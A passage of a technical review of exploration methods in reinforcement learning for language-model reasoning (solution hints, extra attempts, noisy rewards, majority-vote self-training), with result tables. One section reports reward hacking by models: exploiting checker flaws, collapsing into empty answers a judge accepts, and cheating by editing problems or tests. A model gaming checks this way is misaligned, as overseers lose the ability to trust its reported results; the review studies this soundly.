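A key phrase is weak evidence that the model used the reasoning it represents. In one heavily steered rollout, the model met the requirement by writing "Going back to the soldiers whose chests" in the middle of nonsense. Such rollouts were less accurate, and low weights reduce their influence. After training with Ctrl-R, models used several of the reasoning patterns more often on MATH-500, and the solutions containing them were more often correct. But the researchers identified the patterns by searching for phrases, so a solution could count as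 working backwards without doing so.

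## Training trials that give help or extra attempts on hard problems

If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, 96% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from those groups under GRPO. Branching methods such as FR3E discard these problems. To train on them, a developer can help the model, for example by showing it the start of a solution, or give it more attempts. Helping requires a source for the help, and the model must eventually solve the problems without it. Extra attempts need only computing power, but the number required grows as the success rate falls.

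### POPE: showing the model the start of a solution

*POPE* (privileged on-policy exploration; Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) puts part of a human-written solution in the prompt and lets the model finish it. The solution is "privileged" because the model sees it only during training, and the training is "on-policy" because the model learns from its own rollouts.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on 256 hard mathematics problems. The model had failed all 128 attempts at each problem, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. To decide how much help to give, they cut each human solution at several evenly spaced points and showed the model the opening up to each cut. They kept the shortest opening that led to at least one correct answer. If none did, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.

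POPE trains on every problem both with and without the opening of a solution, in equal numbers. The assisted version includes an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. The reward still depends only on the final answer, and GRPO trains the model only on the text it writes itself. A longer opening would make success easier but leave the model little more than routine work to practise.

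### How practice with help could carry over

Suppose a problem needs a clever substitution followed by a long calculation. The model finds the substitution in 2% of attempts and then completes the calculation 5% of the time, so it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it is given the substitution at the start of its solution, it can practise the calculation. Once it gets the calculation right half the time, it solves the problem without help once in 100 attempts, even though it is no better at finding the substitution. Unaided attempts now succeed often enough for training to reinforce the substitution as well.

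Qu and colleagues explain POPE in a similar way, but they note that an unaided attempt might never reach a point like the one where the opening ends. They think reasoning models overcome this because they often go back, check earlier steps and start again from near the beginning, so the assisted rollouts include successes from points that the model could also reach alone.

To test this, they changed the instructions to forbid the model from repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning the partial solution. The model became better at the assisted problems and worse at the unaided ones, as their explanation predicts. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained with the original instructions reused ideas from the assisted solutions when it worked alone, while the model trained with the changed instructions did not.

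A simpler explanation for the same result is that POPE may teach some of the human's steps through the model's paraphrase of them. When a model paraphrases the opening, the paraphrase becomes part of the rollout, and GRPO reinforces it if the answer is right. The changed instructions removed both the paraphrasing and the backtracking, so the test can't separate their effects.

### What the help added

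The table shows pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent. The "hard problems" column covers the 256 training problems, tested without openings. HMMT is a mathematics tournament that is usually harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| Hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
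| Hard, with POPE | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
| Hard + 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

The base model had failed all 128 attempts at each hard problem, but it succeeded in 0.6% of new attempts, so many of these problems were very hard but not impossible. At that success rate, the model would fail 128 attempts in a row about half the time. In each pass through the 256 problems, roughly ten groups of eight attempts would contain a success at the 32,000-token limit, and probably fewer at the 16,000-token limit used in training. This helps explain how ordinary training reached 13.6% without help.

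Compared with ordinary training on the hard problems, POPE raised pass@1 by only 2 points but pass@16 by almost 10. The help mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least occasionally.

The model may have memorised some answers to its training problems, so AIME and HMMT are better tests of whether the skill carries over to new ones. When the training set contained only hard problems, ordinary training raised pass@1 on HMMT by 2 points and POPE raised it by almost 9. With 1,000 easy problems added, POPE made no real difference on AIME but still raised HMMT pass@1 by 3.4 points and pass@16 by 10. This is good evidence that practice with help can improve unaided work on new problems, although it comes from one small model and two competitions.

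Training the model to imitate the same human solutions hurt its performance. Fine-tuning on full solutions left it at 2.0% on the hard problems and reduced its AIME accuracy from 48.1% to 33.9%. When it imitated the openings followed by its own successful endings, AIME accuracy fell less, to 38.1%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people write solutions and how the model reasons. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, Llama benefited from imitating long reasoning traces.

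### When easy problems get in the way

Adding 256 easy problems to ordinary training reduced pass@1 on the hard problems from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 reduced it to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to *ray interference*, a tendency for reinforcement learning to keep improving a model on tasks where it already earns rewards, at the expense of other tasks that share the same parameters.

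Most of the training signal can come from easy problems. The base model solves these about 30% of the time, so 94% of groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers. A pass through 256 easy problems gives about 241 groups with a training signal, compared with about ten from the hard problems. Song and colleagues found that settling on answers to solved problems can also make attempts at unsolved ones less varied.

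Qu and colleagues repeated the experiment with just one easy and one hard problem. An easy problem on an unrelated topic slowed learning on the hard one considerably. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up training according to the main text, but according to a figure caption, training was slower than on the hard problem alone. Adding the assisted version of the hard problem worked best.

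*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the opposite effect on a graph-search task. The base model never produced a correct answer, and detailed rewards, incentives for variety and better credit assignment did not help. Adding easier examples to the training set eventually let the model solve the original task.

The difference may arise because an easier graph search can exercise the same procedure as a hard one, while an easy competition problem may have little in common with a hard one. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) similarly argues that not every coding problem has a natural progression from easy to hard, and that training on loosely related tasks doesn't reliably help.

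Some of the methods that reward variety also failed on POPE's hard problems. With an entropy bonus or looser clipping, the model solved about as few problems as with ordinary GRPO, while its entropy grew out of control. Training on pass@k gave worse results as k increased, although in theory it gives rarely solved problems more weight. When rollouts share a reward because one is right, the wrong ones get some of the credit. This weakens the contrast between right and wrong answers, which matters most when right answers are scarce.

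### Other forms of help

POPE gives the model the same opening throughout training. StepHint, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead provides stepwise hints at several levels. Amani and colleagues adjust the length of the partial solution during training. Qu and colleagues argue that this adjustment is necessary for models that write short answers but not for reasoning models, which return to earlier steps on their own.

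*QuestA* (2025) also puts a partial solution in the prompt, and gives a theoretical estimate of how many training samples this saves. If the model's chance of writing a correct solution without a hint is below δ, training on a number of samples proportional to 1/δ may well leave the model unchanged. If a hint raises that chance to δ′, a number proportional to 1/δ′ is enough to learn a policy that solves the original questions at least 99% of the time. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 10% would therefore reduce the number of samples about a hundredfold.

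The proof treats the policy as a table of possible answers to each question, so an algorithm can enter a solution found with a hint directly under the original question. A language model has no such table and has to learn to produce the solution without the hint. The released QuestA model solved few new problems in Shan Yang's comparison.

NuRL, the method in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, needs only the correct answer to each problem, not a worked solution. The model sees the answer, writes reasoning that leads to it, and then writes an abstract hint about the core knowledge required. This makes help much easier to provide. But, as with P2S, the reasoning may be a rationalization, and the resulting hint could steer later rollouts towards the same bad argument.

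### More attempts at failed problems

In September 2026, Noukhovitch and colleagues published a method that gives the model extra attempts instead of hints. They describe a "Matthew effect" in training, where the model improves most on easy problems, while problems it fails in all 32 attempts mostly stay unsolved. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also finds that RLVR mainly improves performance on problems that are already easy for the model.

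The Never Give Up method runs more rollouts on unsolved problems. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which a group with no fully correct answer has a 50% chance of triggering eight new rollouts from scratch.

For a problem with a 5% success rate, this raises the chance of finding at least one success per visit from 34% to 45%. The average number of rollouts also rises by a third, from 8 to 10.7, so each rollout is no more productive than before. The method saves rollouts on problems the model already solves, because they don't trigger a retry. If the model can't solve a problem at all, each visit uses 12 rollouts on average and the model learns nothing from them.

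### Continuing after a failure

A model that starts over can repeat the same mistake, so Sarch and colleagues let a failed rollout continue. Their models search large, cluttered images for small details by zooming in on one region at a time. About 75% of one model's failures and 85% of another's came from giving up or answering too soon.

In a method called Persistent Exploration, the program deletes a wrong answer and the reasoning just before it. It keeps the record of the regions the model has inspected, adds a sentence about needing more evidence, and makes the model zoom in again. This repeats until the model answers correctly or reaches its limit. Between 18% and 29% of failed attempts recovered, and the share of groups with no correct answer fell from 38% to 23% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

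The model has no answer key at test time, so Sarch and colleagues also train it to judge whether to accept its answer or try again, and they penalize premature wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on VisualProbe, the benchmark whose training questions they used.

| Training | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.5% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 62.7% |
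| Never Give Up | 59.4% | 68.0% |
| Persistent Exploration | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| Persistent Exploration, no training to judge answers | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| Persistent Exploration, no penalty for premature answers | 65.1% | 67.8% |

Extra attempts from scratch accounted for much of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. Keeping the record of earlier searches further improved results on hard questions, even without training the model to judge its answers. But without that training, Persistent Exploration did slightly worse overall than Never Give Up, so its lead depends partly on the model learning when to stop.

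Forcing the ordinary model to use all its turns raised its accuracy on hard questions only to 52.8%, so more searching at test time does not fully explain the result.

Visual search suits Never Give Up particularly well because each failed look rules out part of the image. A failed proof may rule out much less, and keeping it in the model's context could lead the model to repeat the same approach. The results don't show how well the method works in mathematics or programming.

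### A first success may not be enough

Even when a model finds a correct solution during training, it may learn to solve only that problem. Shan Yang tested this on physics problems that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model almost never solved. Yang tried five ways of supplying a problem's setup, which includes the governing principle and the relevant quantities. These included hints, a teacher's derivation and questions about the setup.

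The model's solve rate on a problem rose only after it had sampled a success on that problem. On new problems, the model finished more of its answers, but the finished answers were no more reliable. Supplying the setup changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang could not show that it improved results on new problems more than ordinary training did. The trial was small, so a modest benefit remains possible.

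*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* finds that a substantial share of initially hard problems resist training even when correct rollouts are available. Updates from these problems have little in common with updates from the rest, and the reasoning in their solutions doesn't generalize. Changing the optimization or sampling method did not make them learnable. Duan notes that correct solutions were about as likely under the model for these problems as for learnable ones, so rarity alone doesn't explain the failure.

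Lucky answers might explain some cases. On a problem that the model can't solve properly, the first rewarded rollout may have reached the right answer by guessing or by making two errors that cancel out. Extra attempts make this more likely. Both POPE and the visual-search trial reward final answers without checking the reasoning.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports that training on hard problems raised pass@k, including on problems the base model had never solved, while training on easy ones lowered it. But prolonged training on hard problems reduced pass@1 because the model lost the ability to solve easy ones. POPE's hard-only runs did not show this loss on AIME.

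### Choosing among rollouts after sampling

A developer could also leave the number of attempts unchanged and train only on the most informative ones. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *DataFlex-RL*. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with 13 configurations, repeating each with the same 12 random seeds, and measured accuracy on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, logic and science.

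Ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy by 7.8 points. Eight methods for selecting or reweighting rollouts did not reliably improve on it, since every 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Their averages were within about one point of each other. Three methods that adjusted the mix of subjects during training also failed to beat a fixed, equal mix.

These results are a reason for caution about trials with one run per method, since several of the reported gains from branching and diversity bonuses are also about a point. The choice of benchmarks matters too. In a separate comparison, Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations on all 12 benchmarks and then on six of them, mostly in mathematics. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so methods that ranked higher on the mathematics-heavy set tended to rank lower on the full one.

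Duan suggests that selection fails because the usual signals don't identify the problems on which a model will improve. Among predictors that didn't use the results of an earlier training run, the best explained only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one base model and 24% for another. One of the strongest predictors was the success rate of a larger model from the same family, which reflects whether a problem is solvable more than how close the smaller model is to solving it.

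Selection has a more basic limitation on problems that the model almost never solves. It happens after the model has written its rollouts, so it can't turn a failed group into a successful one. One of the tested filters keeps a group of five only if more than 20% and less than 80% of the answers are right, which means two or three correct answers. It therefore discards groups with only one correct answer, because one in five is exactly 20%.

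Liang and colleagues' negative result is therefore compatible with gains from POPE or Never Give Up, which change what the model samples.

### Difficulty, transfer and budget

POPE gave the model the opening of a solution, which commits it to a particular path, while the physics trial described the physical setup, which may contain ideas the model already has. In Shan Yang's comparison of released models, the base models' wrong solutions often included the decisive step but failed to carry it through. If the same was true of the training problems, the model needed help carrying out its ideas, and describing the setup would not have provided it. Qu and colleagues think that even a solution opening may not be enough for problems that require knowledge the model lacks, and that the model may need to learn from the solution directly.

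The number of visits to each problem also matters. At a success rate of 0.5%, a group of five rollouts contains a success about once in 40 visits. POPE's hard set had only 256 problems, so training could return to each one often. Liang and colleagues' runs drew on 15,000 problems over 300 steps, so they could return to each one much less often. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that a hard problem can need hundreds or thousands of training steps before the model suddenly learns to solve it. A short run could therefore miss the improvement. The paper also reports that a large mixed training set dilutes practice on hard problems.

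A benchmark may also contain too few hard problems to show a gain on them. With 1,000 easy problems in the training set, POPE improved pass@1 on AIME by only 0.1 points but pass@16 on HMMT by 10 points. Averaging over a dozen benchmarks could hide this kind of effect.

None of these trials compares solution openings with extra attempts on the same problems using the same amount of compute. If an opening raises the success rate from 0.5% to 10%, the expected number of attempts needed for a first success falls from 200 to 10. But that success is on the assisted problem, and whether ten assisted attempts are more useful than 200 unaided ones depends on how much of the skill remains when the opening is removed.

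## Trials that combine structured exploration with weak rewards

Almost all of the exploration trials so far rewarded answers that matched a correct answer key. When the reward is unreliable, a method that finds more unusual solutions may also find more wrong answers that earn the reward. There is little direct evidence on this. Two trials compared exploration methods while adding known amounts of error to the reward, and two others changed how a model explores while it grades itself. Most of the models were small, and most came from the Qwen family.

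### When most rewarded solutions are wrong

Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 10 are right, and 8 of those are rewarded. The other 990 are wrong, and 99 of those are also rewarded. So 99 of the 107 rewarded rollouts, or more than 92%, are wrong.

A single update is therefore usually misleading. With an accurate checker, 92% of groups of eight would contain no success and leave the model unchanged. With this checker, 60% of groups contain at least one reward. If a group contains exactly one, the rewarded rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and is probably wrong. Extra attempts don't solve the problem, because a program that samples until something earns a reward will stop after about 9 attempts on average, usually at a wrong solution. With an accurate checker, it would stop after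 about 100.

If the reward errors are independent, averaging over many updates corrects for them. The mean reward is 0.107, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.693 for a right solution and −0.007 for a wrong one. If the 990 wrong rollouts in every 1,000 are divided evenly among 99 different mistakes, each mistake receives about one reward, while the right solution receives eight. But ten visits to the problem, with eight rollouts each, would produce about eight false rewards and probably no true one, so a short training run may end before the errors average out.

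### Exploration with controlled errors

Exploration bonuses can respond to these errors differently from the ordinary reward. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose a bonus called effective entropy, which is the usual entropy formula with all rejected solutions left out. It gives the largest extra push to accepted solutions that the policy considers unlikely. If the checker accepts a share f of wrong solutions and rejects a share m of right ones, the expected bonus becomes

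f × (entropy of all solutions) + (1 − f − m) × (effective entropy)

GRPO cancels the effect of f on the ordinary reward by subtracting the group mean, but here the first term remains. It acts as a plain entropy bonus, which also encourages variety among wrong solutions. In the example above, f is 0.1 and 1 − f − m is 0.7. If right solutions are individually about as improbable as wrong ones, effective entropy is only about 1% of the total, and the bonus mostly encourages variety among wrong solutions.

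Fu and colleagues tested milder conditions. They used a reward with random errors to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives average accuracy and then pass@32 on six mathematics benchmarks, as percentages averaged over three runs.

| Checker | GRPO | GRPO + effective entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.4 / 70.1 | 50.6 / 71.6 |
| Rejects 10% of right solutions | 47.8 / 69.3 | 49.9 / 70.8 |
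| Accepts 5% of wrong solutions | 47.6 / 68.9 | 49.6 / 70.4 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong solutions | 46.8 / 67.7 | 48.8 / 69.6 |

The bonus added about 2 points of accuracy in every row, so small random errors didn't cancel its benefit. False positives lowered both methods' accuracy more than twice as much as the same rate of false negatives. However, the model was already fairly good at its training problems, earning a reward on 29% of its rollouts early in training when the checker was accurate. At that success rate, a checker that accepts 10% of wrong solutions gives about a fifth of its rewards to wrong solutions, a far smaller share than in the example.

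With an accurate checker, the bonus also led a 7-billion-parameter model to use more distinct strategies, with the average among eight correct solutions to the same problem rising from 2.31 to 2.68. But the extra variety didn't make the reasoning noticeably sounder. In a blind check, 92.5% of the correct answers had sound reasoning under GRPO and 93.0% with the bonus.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, tested much larger errors on models that process images. The two tasks were pointing to an item on a screenshot and identifying a pet's breed. The researchers replaced a chosen share of the labels with wrong ones, so the same wrong answer for a mislabelled example earned the reward every time. Their method maximises entropy for most of training and then minimises it, switching after 800 of 1,000 steps on the screenshot task.

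The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Before training, it scored 70.6% on screenshots and 59.2% on pets.

| Task and training | All labels wrong | Half wrong | None wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, GRPO | 71.0% | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Screenshots, maximise entropy | 73.6% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Screenshots, minimise entropy | 73.2% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| Screenshots, two stages | 75.8% | 80.2% | 83.6% |
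| Pets, GRPO | 54.7% | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| Pets, maximise entropy | 51.0% | 67.8% | 69.8% |
| Pets, minimise entropy | 59.3% | 68.6% | 70.4% |
| Pets, two stages | 54.3% | 68.4% | 70.0% |

On screenshots, the two-stage method helped most when many labels were wrong. But when at least half the labels were wrong, minimising entropy throughout helped nearly as much as maximising it, so greater variety can't fully explain the benefit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* similarly reports that minimising entropy, which discourages exploration, can raise accuracy in text models.

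On the pet-breed task, the two-stage method made almost no difference, and maximising entropy with every label wrong left the model 8 points worse than before training. This may be because a wrong label only does harm if the model sometimes produces it, as Yang and colleagues found with active and inactive errors. With only 37 breeds to choose from, an uncertain model will sometimes name the wrong breed that earns the reward, but it is less likely to hit one particular wrong spot on a screenshot.

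Xu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has some natural protection against wrong labels because it learns nothing from a label that no rollout matches. Exploration can weaken this protection. If it raises the share of rollouts that match a wrong label from 1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight with at least one match rises from 7.7% to 34%.

The benefit also depended on the model. On screenshots with half the labels wrong, the two-stage method raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.8% but lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's from 32.8% to 25.2%. The smaller model started training at only 11.2%, so it may have produced too few right answers for exploration to help. But the method did help the smaller model on an object-detection task with equally noisy labels.

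Maximising entropy first and minimising it later beat the reverse order by 3.4 to 5.6 points on screenshots. This supports exploring early, but the reverse order also ends by making the model less certain, which could itself lower accuracy.

### Finding a repeatable flaw

Averaging doesn't help if the checker always accepts the same mistake. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 contains this mistake. In 5,000 rollouts, the policy has a 39% chance of making it at least once. If an exploration method makes the mistake ten times as common, the chance rises to over 99%. Once the mistake appears, GRPO reinforces it as it would a good method. A bonus for rare solutions reinforces its first few repetitions even more, because the mistake is still rare at that point.

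*Checking the Checkers* describes a study by Egashira and colleagues in which the damage from a checker's flaw depended on how often the model triggered it at the start, multiplied by the extra reward it brought. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with an accurate checker. A flaw that worked only half the time did not spread. Chance also affects whether a model finds a flaw. In another study the review covers, 5 of 10 training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

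Once a policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the tests, very little training can be enough to make the exploit widespread. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a run of 320 rollouts raised the share of solutions that passed the tests from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

None of these experiments varied how the policy explored during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment in which models can cheat by editing the problem or its tests, comes closest, but it compared temperatures only after training. A 7-billion-parameter model cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely token and 85.0% at a temperature of 1. These rates measure how consistently a trained model cheats, not how it learned to cheat. The claim that wider search finds flaws sooner is therefore supported by the arithmetic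 but not by a direct test.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) has a design that would suit a trial of structured exploration with weak rewards. It trains a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scores every rollout, so the gap between the training reward and the true reward can be measured at each step. Training against one of the weakened checkers lowered the true reward in every repeated run. Changing only the exploration method would show whether wider search makes this gap grow faster.

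### More votes from branching

When a model grades itself by majority vote, exploration changes the reward as well as the attempts, because the rollouts cast the votes. More rollouts make the vote more stable but not necessarily more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for a simplified case with one right and one wrong answer. If the model is right with probability ½ − γ, the chance that a vote of m rollouts picks the wrong answer is at least

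1 − e^(−2mγ²)

For a model that is right 40% of the time, this minimum is 72% with 64 rollouts and over 99% with 256. Extra rollouts would only make the wrong label more certain. *TTVS* (2026), a later method for self-directed exploration, uses the same majority-vote reward, so it has the same limit.

*ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses branching to collect votes with fewer tokens. The policy writes 12 solutions, and the program restarts each one twice from each of its two most uncertain tokens. This gives 12 × (1 + 4) = 60 votes. If the restarts begin halfway through on average, the 60 votes take about as many tokens as 36 full solutions. The baseline, TTRL, draws 64 separate solutions. Both methods train on the test problems without the answers.

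| Model | AIME 2024, TTRL → branching | AMC, TTRL → branching | MATH-500, TTRL → branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% → 21.0% | 48.9% → 50.8% | 73.0% → 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9% → 9.2% | 40.7% → 41.7% | 72.2% → 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% → 16.9% | 32.3% → 35.4% | 63.7% → 59.5% |

Llama's gain on AIME equals about two problems out of 30, while its loss on MATH-500 equals 21 out of 500. Liu and colleagues report only single-attempt accuracy, so these results don't show whether branching preserved variety. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in tokens because their training software runs separate solutions more efficiently than trees.

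A second change limits the influence of weak votes. If the winning answer has a share q of the votes, each rollout that agrees with it has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). This is +3 when q is 10% but only +0.65 when q is 70%, so the least certain labels produce the largest positive advantages. Capping advantages at 2 raised AIME accuracy by 2.1 to 3.6 points in the three models without adding any exploration. Another version, which weights solutions by the model's confidence in them, raised it by 3.5 to 5.2 points.

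Liu and colleagues also raised the temperature to increase variety. This made the majority labels less accurate, and training collapsed when they combined branching with too high a temperature.

### Rewarding novelty within the vote

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, combine majority voting with a novelty reward in a method called EVOL-RL. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the label. Another model turns each solution's reasoning into an embedding, and the program compares the embeddings. A solution scores low on novelty if it resembles the others on its side of the vote or has a near-copy anywhere in the group. The program rescales novelty from 0 to 1 on each side and assigns these rewards:

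majority answer: 0.5 + 0.5 × novelty

minority answer: −1 + 0.5 × novelty

A minority answer therefore always earns less than a majority answer, however novel it is. If the majority is wrong, a correct answer still earns less than every wrong majority answer, though novelty reduces its penalty. Even when all the answers in a group agree, the rescaling creates differences in reward, so training can still change the model. These differences favour unusual derivations of the shared answer, whether or not that answer is right.

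EVOL-RL also uses an entropy bonus and DAPO's looser clipping limit. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the MATH-500 problems without their answers. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent. EMPO, Co-Reward and ECHO are other methods that train without labels.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 / 30.0 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 67.4 / 89.6 |
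| TTRL | 7.2 / 29.9 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 79.3 / 83.2 |
| ECHO | 10.5 / 31.7 | 10.6 / 30.6 | 78.5 / 86.4 |
| EMPO | 9.5 / 26.3 | 11.8 / 31.6 | 79.9 / 88.9 |
| Co-Reward | 10.5 / 30.3 | 13.6 / 25.9 | 77.6 / 89.2 |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 11.1 / 34.8 | 12.1 / 27.0 | 79.3 / 88.7 |
| EVOL-RL | 16.1 / 41.9 | 19.0 / 43.2 | 79.8 / 93.8 |

Majority voting can remove variety completely. A model trained with TTRL on the 30 AIME 2024 problems scored 16.7% on them for both pass@1 and pass@16, so it was always right on five problems and always wrong on the other 25. With EVOL-RL, pass@1 was 20.6% and pass@16 was 40.9%. In this setting, removing EVOL-RL's entropy bonus did more harm than removing its novelty reward, and lowered pass@1 to the untrained model's 10.0%.

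EVOL-RL also outperformed TTRL on OctoThinker-8B, a model from outside the Qwen3 family. The model's pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 13.5% before training, 10.8% after TTRL and 30.3% after EVOL-RL.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how many problems with a wrong majority answer still had at least one right answer. Over 180 steps on MATH-500, this share fell from 46.6% to 34.4% with TTRL but stayed at about 50% with EVOL-RL. The measure is somewhat noisy, since the two starting values come from the same untrained model and differ by 3.5 points, but TTRL's decline is much larger than that. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other fixes for majority voting mostly treat wrong labels as a constant problem and do not address this kind of decline during training.

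Training appears to have stayed stable for those 180 steps. Entropy and solution length first fell with both methods, then recovered only with EVOL-RL. A longer run could still fail, since He and colleagues saw majority voting collapse after as many as 1,000 steps. By step 105, EVOL-RL's solutions were about four times as long as TTRL's, and longer reasoning could explain part of the gain.

Weighting novelty too heavily made the model less accurate than it was before training. When Zhou and colleagues raised the multiplier on novelty from its usual 0.5, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 79.8% to 77.4% with a multiplier of 1, 59.6% with 1.5 and 36.4% with 2. The untrained model scored 67.4%. Above 1.5, an unusual minority answer can earn a higher reward than a common majority one.

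The same three components also helped when the reward came from a correct answer key. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH training set with both weak and accurate rewards, which allows a rough comparison of how much exploration helps in each case. The table shows the gain in pass@16, in percentage points, over TTRL (first column) and ordinary GRPO (second column).

| Test | Majority-vote reward | Correct answers |
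|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +6.4 | +3.5 |
| AIME 2024 | +24.4 | +12.7 |
| AIME 2025 | +11.3 | +9.0 |
| AMC | +5.1 | +4.8 |
| GPQA (science) | +7.3 | +7.1 |

On every test, exploration helped at least as much with the weaker reward as with the stronger one. This is probably because majority voting reduces variety more, so exploration has more loss to prevent. The result doesn't mean that exploration made the labels reliable.

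Zhou and colleagues checked whether the variety was real by using a language model to compare pairs of correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The share that used different approaches rose from 11.1% before training to 22.2% after it, but these figures come from only 25 and 51 pairs. The comparison didn't assess whether the steps were sound.

### Weaker models as supervisors

A weaker model can provide solutions for a stronger one to learn from. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) tests this by training students to imitate reasoning traces from smaller teachers, without reinforcement learning of the students. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

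| Student and teacher | Student before | Teacher | All traces | Traces with right answers | Student with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 0.5B teacher | 30.7% | 21.3% | 31.8% | 41.7% | 49.3% |
| 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 30.7% | 30.9% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| 14B student, 7B teacher | 35.9% | 50.5% | 49.9% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| 32B student, 7B teacher | 38.9% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 59.6% |

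Imitating a teacher's reasoning traces sometimes matched GRPO with much less compute. But the 7B teacher scored far higher than its students before training, so it was weaker only in size. The 0.5B teacher was clearly less accurate than its student, and training on all of its traces raised the student's score by only about 1 point. Training on only the traces with correct answers raised it by 11 points, but selecting them requires an answer key. The teachers had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning that used correct answers.

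*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports that teachers that wrote out explicit reasoning were more useful than larger ones that didn't, and that even traces with wrong answers could help. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that Llama needed practice with reasoning traces before it could learn from weak rewards.

A weaker model can also guide exploration without acting as a teacher. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO on problems from the MATH training set. In 20% of cases, the model continued a partial solution written by a much smaller model. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B.

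| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| GRPO + openings from Llama-3.2-1B | 38.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO + openings from Gemma-2-2B | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| GRPO + openings from Qwen2.5-7B itself | 38.1% | 68.8% |

Gemma's openings recovered about two-thirds of the pass@128 that GRPO had lost, with little effect on accuracy. Another language model judged most of the small models' openings unhelpful or misleading. Openings from Qwen models were better but helped less. Shen and colleagues conclude that the openings work by pushing the model into unfamiliar situations, not by guiding it. The benefit was sensitive to the settings. Using Gemma's openings in half of cases instead of a fifth reduced pass@128 to 67.9%, almost the same as with GRPO alone.

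These runs rewarded continuations by checking their answers against the correct ones, so training could reinforce continuations that recovered from a bad opening and discourage those that followed it to a wrong answer. With majority voting, several continuations that followed the same misleading opening could reach the same wrong answer and outvote those that recovered.
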